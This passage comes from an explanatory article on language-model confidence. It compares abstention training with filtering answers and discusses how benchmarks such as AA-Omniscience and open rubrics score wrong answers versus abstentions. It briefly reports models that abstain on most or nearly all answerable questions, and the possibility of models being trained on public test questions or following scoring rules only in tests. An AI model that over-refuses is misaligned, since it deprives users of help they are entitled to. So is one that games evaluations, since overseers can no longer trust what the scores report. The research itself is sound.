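Other confidence estimators have the same weakness. On the six new question sets, a separate classifier had a calibration error of 0.24, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21, and it required a second model of the same size. Wu and colleagues also estimated confidence with the value network, a part of their training algorithm that predicts the reward. It was better calibrated than stated confidence on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.06, but worse on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.67.

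Recalibration could correct the level of the stated confidence, but it requires graded answers from the new subject. Even without graded answers, researchers can check whether the confidences a model gives to different answers add up to at most 100%, as they should if a question has one correct answer. Damani and colleagues found that the RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new subjects, though less so than the binary-reward model's.

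### Confidence or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) questions whether stated confidence measures the chance of being correct. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without being told what would follow. They were then shown their answers again and chose whether to give each one to a user or reply "I don't know".

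Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the four models without extended reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

If this also held after training, a threshold on stated confidence would partly reproduce the model's own tendency to abstain, including its mistakes. But Kumaran did not train the models with a proper scoring rule. Training in *Rewarding Doubt* raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, which shows that stated confidence can track correctness much more closely, at least on familiar questions. Repeating Kumaran's test on such a model would show whether the part of its confidence that doesn't track correctness still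 follows its tendency to commit to an answer.

### What people do with the number

An accurate probability is of little use if people ignore it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system that was sometimes certain and sometimes not. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the system was certain, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. The effect was statistically significant but small, and a difference in confidence doesn't show how often people followed uncertain advice.

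One possible reason comes from interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), in which several participants changed how they interpreted AI confidence during a single interview. Some sensibly used it to decide how carefully to check an answer, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". Participants found correct answers with low confidence confusing but acceptable, while wrong answers with high confidence damaged their trust.

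If the program withholds answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold, users don't have to interpret the scores themselves. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the people who can best judge how bad an error would be may not know what a 75% threshold means. A developer could instead ask them how many correct answers would make up for one wrong one, and compute the threshold from that.

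## Is training to abstain better than filtering a model's answers?

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can train the model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and filter out its least reliable answers. Papers on abstention training usually report that the trained model makes fewer errors than the original model. This doesn't show that training is better than filtering, because the trained model answers fewer questions, and a filter would also reduce errors by withholding answers.

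Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods at equal coverage. They count how many questions the trained model answers, set the filter's threshold to release the same number of answers, and compare the selective risks. If the error penalty is known, one can also compare total points, but the totals don't show why one method scores higher.

### Two ways to lower the risk

At equal coverage, one system can have a lower selective risk than another only if it gives better answers or is better at choosing which ones to withhold. In the hundred-question example, the model gave 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones. A filter that withheld answers below 50% confidence removed 20 of them, of which 16 were wrong. The table compares this filter with two imaginary models that started from the same 100 answers and were then trained to abstain.

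| System | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Withheld questions that were originally wrong | Errors in 80 answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0 | 0 | 16 of 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Trained model A | 6 | 2 | 16 of 20 | 16 | 20% |
| Trained model B | 6 | 2 | 12 of 20 | 20 | 25% |

Model A has a lower risk than the filter only because its answers improved, since its method of selecting which answers to withhold is exactly as accurate. Model B has the same risk as the filter even though its selection is less accurate.

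In general, let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Let A be the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of questions answered. Let D be the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

For model A this gives 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The factor (1 − c)/c is 0.25 at 80% coverage but 4 at 20%, so a small difference in D has a large effect on the risk when a system answers few questions.

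### What abstention training improves

Zhang and colleagues applied this split to three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), without retrieved documents. They compared filters on the untrained models with TruthRL, the three-way reward that gives 0 for abstaining. The table gives averages over the nine pairs of model and question set.

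| Method | Withheld questions that the starting model got wrong (D) | Net improvement in answers (A) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 points |
| Semantic-entropy filter | 84.6% | 0 |
| P(True) filter | 74.8% | 0 |
| Mean log-probability filter | 59.5% | 0 |

TruthRL had an average selective risk of 26.9%, against 31.3% for the semantic-entropy filter. Since the two were about equally good at choosing which questions to answer, TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. The research on image classifiers described earlier found the same pattern. Comparing TruthRL only with the mean log-probability filter would have suggested that training also made the model much better at choosing.

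The filter had a lower risk than the trained model in one case that the averages don't show. With Qwen3-8B on PopQA, the filter's risk was 28.5% and the trained model's was 31.5%. After training, the model answered only 20% of questions. Its D was one point lower than the filter's, which raised its risk by about four points, while its better answers lowered the risk by only 1.2 points.

D is also a flawed measure of learned abstention because it scores each abstention using the starting model's answer. If training teaches a model the right answer and the model still abstains, D counts the abstention as a good decision. A more direct test would apply the filter to an equally well-trained model's answers.

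### Training for accuracy, then filtering

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with a method they call TAPS. They trained the same three models on the same questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a probe to each trained model and used the probe to filter that model's answers. They compared the result with TruthRL at three abstention rewards, for nine comparisons per model.

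| Model | Comparisons in which TAPS had the lower risk | Average difference from TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning model) | 9 of 9 | 5.1 points lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 of 9 | 0.1 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 of 9 | 0.7 points higher |

TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Changing the abstention reward barely changed coverage, so the 27 comparisons mostly repeat nine combinations of model and question set, and they are weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be. TAPS did better in five of the nine combinations. It had a clear advantage on one reasoning model and roughly tied on the other two models.

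TAPS had lower risk than the other abstention methods, by 8.1 points compared with R-Tuning and 9.4 points compared with UCPO. Even a semantic-entropy filter on the untrained models beat R-Tuning and UCPO on average.

Accuracy training lowered the filters' risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, but it can worsen the ranking of the most confident answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, at 15% coverage, the semantic-entropy filter's risk rose from 20% to 37% after accuracy training, possibly because a trained model repeats itself more, so more of its wrong answers have zero entropy and tie with the correct ones. A probe fitted after training had a risk of 24%.

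These comparisons leave out every question on which any method gave a malformed response. This keeps formatting problems from distorting the results, but a deployed system would have to handle those responses too.

### A smaller experiment with Qwen3-14B

Terven and colleagues compared training with filtering on one larger model, Qwen3-14B, with a much smaller training budget. They used reinforcement learning to train four variants that could answer or abstain. The variants differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at once, whether each question came with one threshold or several, and whether the penalty changed with the threshold in the prompt. For filtering, they used recalibrated P(True) and the fine-tuned checker described earlier, a copy of the model trained to judge the original model's answers.

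The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Scores are points per 100 questions, where a correct answer at threshold t earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and an abstention earns 0. Training compared eight responses at once for both variants B and C, but it used three thresholds per question for C and only one for B.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
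|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Trained variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.12 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.56 |
| Trained variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |

The checker released answers to more TriviaQA questions than the P(True) filter, and a smaller share of those answers were wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the P(True) filter released almost nothing. The two filters are easier to compare at the 65% threshold, because both released about 40% of answers there. Of those released answers, 23.0% were wrong with P(True) and 16.2% with the checker.

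Variant B had the same average coverage as the checker but a much higher risk. Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, while the checker learned from 2,000, so this isn't a fair test of reinforcement learning in general. None of the planned comparisons between variants gave a clear result, and the direction of the differences changed between repeated runs. Training the checker took under 40 minutes per run, compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning.

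On NQ-Open, whose questions were unlike the training data, every method scored below zero, which is the score a model would get by always abstaining. Variant C had a lower risk than the P(True) filter at nearly the same coverage. So a low-compute filter calibrated on one set of questions can do worse on another set than a model trained to abstain, although the checker did better than both.

Grading mistakes could have affected these results. In the review of 150 responses mentioned earlier, ChatGPT proposed new labels and one person checked them all. The review confirmed all 64 answers that the grader had marked correct, so every mistake it found was a correct answer marked wrong. With the new labels, the checker's advantage over the P(True) filter on TriviaQA fell only from 1.83 to 1.80 points. The checker's NQ-Open score rose from −1.20 to −0.40, with a 95% interval from −1.52 to 0.64,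 so it may be no worse than always abstaining. The unreviewed responses probably contain more correct answers marked wrong, and fixing those would raise the scores further.

### A trained model with an adjustable threshold

The strongest practical argument for filters has been that their threshold can be adjusted, whereas earlier attempts to train models to follow a threshold in the prompt had largely failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that does respond to a threshold in the prompt.

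They traced the earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty in most groups of responses. Without the division, the large penalties at high thresholds can destabilise training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a threshold t by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, this lowers the penalty for a wrong answer from 9 to 0.9 and the reward for a correct one from 1 to 0.1.

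On average across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge, raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B-Base abstained from 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct from 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again abstained about equally often at every threshold, which directly supports their explanation. Doubling the group size to 16 with the division in place didn't help.

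Terven and colleagues had also left out the division, but their models responded only weakly to the threshold. The amount of training may explain the difference, because He and colleagues used roughly 100 times as many sampled responses.

To compare this with filtering, He and colleagues trained the same base models with RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, and withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below each threshold. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods had nearly the same risk at equal coverage. The model trained to abstain was slightly better when all questions were weighted equally, while the filter was slightly better when all benchmarks were weighted equally. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that abstention training doesn't make a model clearly better at choosing what to withhold.

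The trained model had two advantages at this size. It could reach lower coverage and lower risk than the filter, whose stated confidences were all multiples of 10%. It also adjusted better to the requested threshold, scoring 26.1 points per 100 questions across all thresholds, compared with 23.6 for the filter. But with the 4-billion-parameter model, the filter scored higher, 23.5 to 21.4. Recalibrating the stated confidences might also have improved the filter.

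Neither method was reliable on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model trained to abstain got only 8% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers was on average 37 percentage points below the requested threshold. Both this model and the filtered model would have scored higher by always abstaining.

### Retrieved documents and search

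Zhang and colleagues did not test retrieval or agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a search engine). Published studies of abstention training with retrieval usually don't compare it with a filter at equal coverage, but we can use simple arithmetic to estimate how good a filter would have to be to match it.

On CRAG with documents provided, Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to raise Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% of all questions and cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. Even a perfect filter on the original model would have left 27.2% of all questions answered wrongly at the same coverage. The trained model's answers must therefore have improved, presumably because it learned to use the documents better.

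The model trained only for accuracy gave 60.3% correct and 39.5% wrong answers. A filter on that model would match TruthRL if it withheld about 24 answers per 100 questions and about 84% of the withheld answers were wrong. This seems achievable. In Zhang and colleagues' TriviaQA test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also got about 40% of questions wrong, 87% of the answers withheld by a semantic-entropy filter were wrong when it let through a similar share of answers. But the model in that test wasn't given documents, and accuracy training can make a filter worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

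Larger models show a similar pattern. On CRAG, TruthRL raised Qwen2.5-32B's correct answers from 56.2% to 58.2% and cut its wrong ones from 27.1% to 18.2%. A perfect filter on the original model, one that abstained as often as TruthRL but withheld only wrong answers, would have left 20.2% wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B, TruthRL came within a point of a perfect filter, so better answers probably contributed there too. Abstention training therefore still reduces errors at 70 billion parameters, but these results don't show that it works better than accuracy training and a filter.

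*To Answer or to Abstain* tested abstention training on a seven-billion-parameter agent that searches Wikipedia several times before answering. The reward for abstaining depended on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered the same question correctly. Correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9% and abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2%, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%. For a filter on the original agent to do as well, about 87% of the answers it withheld would have to be wrong. The paper compared its method with other training methods, but not with a filter.

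It also found that this kind of training can fail easily. An agent without prior training on example searches abstained on 99.9% of questions when the reward was 0.05 for abstaining, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct exceeds 5%.

Search can also change how readily a model abstains. *DeclineCraft* tested 27 models on questions about items added to Minecraft after the models' training and after the date of the documents they could search. One search made models more likely to admit that they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 configurations. Allowing up to two more searches made them less likely to admit this than they were after one search in 30 of 40, with almost no gain in accuracy on answerable questions. A developer who adds more searches would therefore need to retest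 abstention, whether training or filtering controls it.

### Choosing between them

For short factual answers, training a model for accuracy and then filtering its answers is a reasonable first choice. Developers often train for accuracy anyway, and they can replace the filter or change its threshold without retraining the model. They can also set the threshold to meet a risk limit.

A filter adds a second component. A fitted probe takes almost no extra compute, while semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers per question. Damani and colleagues describe their separate confidence classifier as computationally demanding, since it is a second large model to train and run. A model trained to abstain doesn't need a filter, which matters most when a developer releases a model for others to run and can't ensure that they will add one.

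Long answers are another reason to train the model to abstain. Suppose a biography contains ten facts, each with an independent 90% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is 35%, so a filter that requires 50% confidence in the whole text would withhold it, even though nine of the facts are probably right. A trained model could instead leave out the one date it is unsure of. A filter can also remove individual claims if each has its own confidence score, but this may leave a gap in the text or an argument without a premise.

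In multi-step work, a filter on the final answer acts too late to prevent a mistaken intermediate step, such as sending a message or deleting a file. A filter could check each step, but the developer would need examples of steps graded as right or wrong. Training on whole tasks, graded only on the final result, can in principle teach an agent when to search again and when to stop. The search-agent study supports this possibility, though its tasks all ended in a short factual answer.

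Developers can also combine abstention training with filtering. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training to withhold some of the answers the model chose to give. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS, but TAPS did better at higher coverage. The filter can only add abstentions, because it has no answer to release when the model has already abstained.

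## How should a benchmark credit a justified "I don't know"?

Whether a cautious model ranks above one that guesses depends on how the benchmark scores errors and abstentions. The same problem arises in exams for people. If a multiple-choice exam counts only correct answers, a student who knows nothing can still get about a fifth of the five-option questions right by guessing. OpenAI points out that some standardized tests have long discouraged blind guessing by deducting points for wrong answers or giving partial credit for questions left blank.

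### Formula scoring

Under formula scoring, a wrong choice among k options loses 1/(k − 1) points. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so its average score is

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

With five options, each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on 100 questions gets about 20 right and 80 wrong, so the deductions cancel the 20 points earned.

For a question with k options, formula scoring sets an error penalty of λ = 1/(k − 1), which gives a confidence threshold of 1/k. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but anyone who knows a little still benefits from guessing. If a student can rule out one of five options, guessing among the other four gains 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points on average.

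The SAT, a US university admissions exam, used this deduction until 2016, when the College Board dropped it to simplify scoring and encourage students to give their best answer to every question. A deduction also makes scores depend on a student's attitude to risk. Suppose two students know the same amount and can each rule out one option on 40 questions. If one guesses and the other leaves the questions blank, the guesser gains 2.5 points on average and the other gains nothing.

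Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied what happened when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its university entrance exam. Women had skipped more questions than men. That gap shrank after the change, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest students.

An examiner who wants to measure only knowledge therefore has a good reason to drop the penalty. This reason is weaker for language models, because a model's willingness to guess affects its users and benchmarks should measure it.

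The size of formula scoring's deduction also doesn't suit open questions. A question about a birthday has 365 possible answers, so formula scoring would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong date, and a guess with a 1% chance of being right would still raise the expected score. For open questions, the penalty has to reflect how much harm an error does instead of the number of possible answers.

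### What each score rewards

| Design | What it rewards | How a model could do well without being reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Net score: correct minus wrong | Answering when the chance of being right is above 50% | Offset many bad guesses with a lot of knowledge |
| Separate counts of correct, wrong and abstained | Nothing, until someone combines the counts | Guess, if readers look only at accuracy |
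| Share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct | Abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer | Abstain on everything |
| Calibration error | Stated confidence that matches accuracy | State the same average confidence for every answer |
| Risk-coverage curve | Accuracy, and ranking correct answers above wrong ones | Rank answers well but never withhold any |
| Open rubric | Adjusting to a stated penalty | Follow the rule only in questions that state one |

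The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses it, and consider it arguably better than accuracy but not appropriate for every use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, such as law and health, with an index of this kind that runs from −100 to 100.

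Guesses that are usually wrong lower a model's expected net score, but a model that makes many of them can still score high. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview led AA-Omniscience with a score of 13, VentureBeat reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, so the model must have answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10 with an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, which means it answered about 33% wrongly. Gemini ranked higher despite making more errors because it also answered more questions correctly.

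The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a hallucination rate of 88%, so Gemini 3 Pro had gained knowledge without becoming more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had abstained on half of the questions it got wrong, its net score would have been about 20 points higher.

SimpleQA's graders count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so a reader can compute a score with any penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote only SimpleQA's accuracy, contrary to its developers' intentions. A factual-accuracy benchmark from Google also reports a separate "hedging rate". Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends that journalists pay attention to this rate, because a model that hedges more may suit their work better than one that always answers.

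Humanity's Last Exam asks for a confidence score with each answer and reports calibration error. As discussed earlier, this error can be zero for a model that is always wrong. Kalai and colleagues also object that, in many applications, withholding a doubtful answer would be better than showing it with a low confidence score, particularly if users ignore the score.

A risk-coverage curve can be drawn without choosing a penalty, but it measures only how well a model's confidence scores could help someone select answers. A chatbot could therefore have an excellent curve and still answer every question.

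### Results in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which it says has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version, and it corrected ambiguous questions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models Artificial Analysis (2025) tested scored only slightly above zero. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1 because its questions are harder, so the improvement is probably real.

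The published figures are enough to work out how two of these models behave. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, its wrong answers make up 0.11(1 − a) of all questions, so

a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%. The table uses these estimates to calculate scores per 100 questions at other penalties.

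| Model | Correct | Wrong | Other | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

"Other" includes abstentions and partial answers. Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.54, and Carbon scores higher above that. The scores at λ = 3 and λ = 9 come from applying those penalties to the same responses. If Fable 5.1 had been told that each error would lose nine points, it might have abstained more.

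In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists. Voss may have confused Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, which is listed at 4%. The 4.2% figure is also close to the share of all questions that Carbon answers wrongly, about 4.6%.

This second possibility shows how easy the rate is to misread. A rate of 11% means that when Carbon fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time, not that 11% of all its answers are false. If we count its partial answers as abstentions, Carbon's selective risk is about 7%, and Fable 5.1's is about 24%.

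Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score isn't among the top three. We can calculate from its rate that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

The rate can also get worse when a model improves. In the hundred-question example, the model gave 60 correct and 20 wrong answers and abstained 20 times, so its hallucination rate was 50%. Suppose it learns to give the four correct answers it had been withholding. It makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 20/36, or 56%, because the denominator counts wrong answers and abstentions, and there are now four fewer abstentions. The net score rises by four, since each additional correct answer adds a point.

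Developers could also raise their scores by training on published questions. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

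### Do major leaderboards count errors?

OpenAI argued in 2025 that adding a few tests of hallucination wouldn't be enough, because developers would still compete on the main accuracy scoreboards. At least one widely followed leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has since added AA-Omniscience to the benchmarks it combines into a single figure. VentureBeat reported that accuracy and hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25% in version 4 of the index. In version 5.0.1, accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%.

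The weight for avoiding hallucinations has therefore fallen, while the weight for accuracy has risen. Four other benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2 and HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam), make up 45% of the index and still score each attempt as a pass or a fail. HLE-Diamond's prompt still asks for a confidence score, but only the answer counts towards the index.

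Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate also creates some odd incentives. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to the index:

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate).

A model that abstained on every question would get 5 points, as would a model that answered every question and got half of them right. Both would get a net score of 0.

For a model like Fable 5.1, even answering correctly instead of abstaining can lower the total. With 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 other responses, AA-Omniscience contributes 8.36 points, of which 6.80 come from accuracy and 1.56 from the hallucination rate. If one of the abstentions becomes a correct answer, the contribution falls to 8.35, because accuracy adds 0.10 points but the higher hallucination rate removes about 0.11. The effect is tiny, but the net score would avoid it.

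Some tests of longer work penalize false statements in another way. For Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal tasks that isn't part of the index, Artificial Analysis checks each document a model produces against the source files and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even if the document meets every requirement. This stops a model from earning points with an invented fact that the other checks miss. But a document that openly leaves a gap can also get no credit if the missing fact is one of the requirements, and in that case inventing the fact can't lower the score.

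Tests of agents can offer an explicit way to abstain. In AA-Briefcase, which gives models office projects based on thousands of files, an agent can abandon a task and explain why. The prompt allows this only if the task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing, and not to avoid a difficult task. The option therefore covers the equivalent of unanswerable questions, but not tasks that are possible and that the agent is likely to get wrong.

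### Telling the model the rule

A benchmark that doesn't state its penalty for errors can penalize a reasonable choice. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. It should answer if an error loses one point and abstain if an error loses three. If the question doesn't mention the penalty, the model has to guess how much caution the benchmark's designers wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Kalai and colleagues warn that if the points don't match the real value of each outcome, an overconfident or underconfident model can outscore one that handles uncertainty well.

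Their solution is the open rubric, a question that states how the grader will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. For the net score, the question could say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, it could say that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

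A benchmark can describe the same rule as a penalty for errors or as credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the second version because its threshold is easier to see. If an abstention earns 75% of a point, the threshold is 75%. In a smaller test, stating the rule as a penalty gave similar results.

Any existing benchmark could state a penalty, λ, for wrong answers without changing its questions. Asking each question with several penalties would also test whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. A model that always guesses would do well at λ = 0 and badly at λ = 9, and a model that always abstains would do the reverse.

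### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree. They gave the same four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a stated rule. The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

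| Model | No rule, λ = 0 | No rule, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy when no scoring rule was stated, but when one was, it raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). A developer who compared models on open-rubric scores would therefore have a reason to adopt the check whatever the penalty.

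The check worked differently at λ = 0. Abstaining has no benefit when only correct answers count, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The small gains in accuracy come from this choice, and a developer could have made the same change without an open rubric. The rubric lets one system switch between abstaining and choosing as the scoring requires.

At λ = 1, the penalty favoured the check even when the rule wasn't stated. Stating the rule also raised scores without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. With the rule stated, the check added less to the scores of three of the four models, presumably because they were already abstaining on some of the questions it would have caught.

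The rule also affected accuracy. Opus 4.5 got 37% of questions right without a rule and 46% when told to make its best guess. Without a rule, it abstained on about a third of the questions, so ordinary accuracy understated how much it knew. Its extra guesses were right only about 27% of the time, so abstaining on those questions would have scored better at λ = 1.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the scoring rule. Each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score below zero means that more than 25% of a model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9. With one exception, the models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough to bring their scores up to zero.

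Kalai and colleagues didn't design the experiment to rank the models. They used default settings and didn't adjust for cost, and the check requires three responses to each question instead of one. The models are also about a year old, so newer ones may follow a stated penalty better.

### GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini

On SimpleQA, o4-mini had been more accurate than the more cautious GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues repeated the test with an open rubric, telling both models that only correct answers would earn credit, and GPT-5-mini was then more accurate.

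| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini now scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. This means o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

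The same numbers give an estimate of how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about an additional 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy. Roughly 9% of the additional answers were therefore correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without a rule. At that rate, abstaining on the extra questions was better at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.1. The estimate is uncertain because the new instructions may also have changed some of the answers the model was already giving.

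### Objections to penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Questions without a rubric are therefore closer to normal use, and a good open-rubric score doesn't show how a model will respond to them. In the experiment, Opus 4.5 abstained by default on about a third of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1%. A model could also learn to follow scoring instructions in tests but continue to guess in conversation.

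Open rubrics still directly test one realistic use. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes standing instructions for it, and could state a threshold there. To cover chatbots used without such instructions, a benchmark would also need to report how the model behaves when given no rule.

A related objection is that no single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift, which could be dangerous. Even for the lift, an overestimate is worse than an underestimate. The choice of penalty can also decide which model ranks first, as the comparison of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 shows. Publishing the separate counts, or scores at several penalties, would let each reader choose a penalty. A leaderboard that needs one figure still has to pick one, as accuracy leaderboards already do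 by setting the penalty to zero.

Frequent abstention might also drive users away. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions by default, and a chatbot that declined most everyday questions wouldn't be very useful. Hard factual tests exaggerate the problem, since people also ask many questions that models can answer easily. Benchmark scores don't measure how many users would leave, so finding out would require user studies.

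If abstaining does have a cost, a scoring rule can include it. Suppose an abstention loses d points instead of earning 0. Answering is then better when

p − λ(1 − p) > −d,

which means that p is above (λ − d)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and d = 0.2, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. The cost of abstaining is therefore a reason to adjust the threshold. It would justify answering every question only if an abstention were as bad as an error.

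Three categories also leave out much of what a helpful person would say. "I would guess 1998, but check the record" gives a possible answer and a warning, and neither "correct" nor "wrong" describes it fully. Kalai and colleagues suggest adapting benchmarks to handle such language. One option is to have people judge the responses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked several chatbots the same 22 questions over ten weeks. Its staff rated the responses on five criteria, including transparency, which covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations. These ratings capture more than a three-way count, but the work involved limits how many questions such a test can include.

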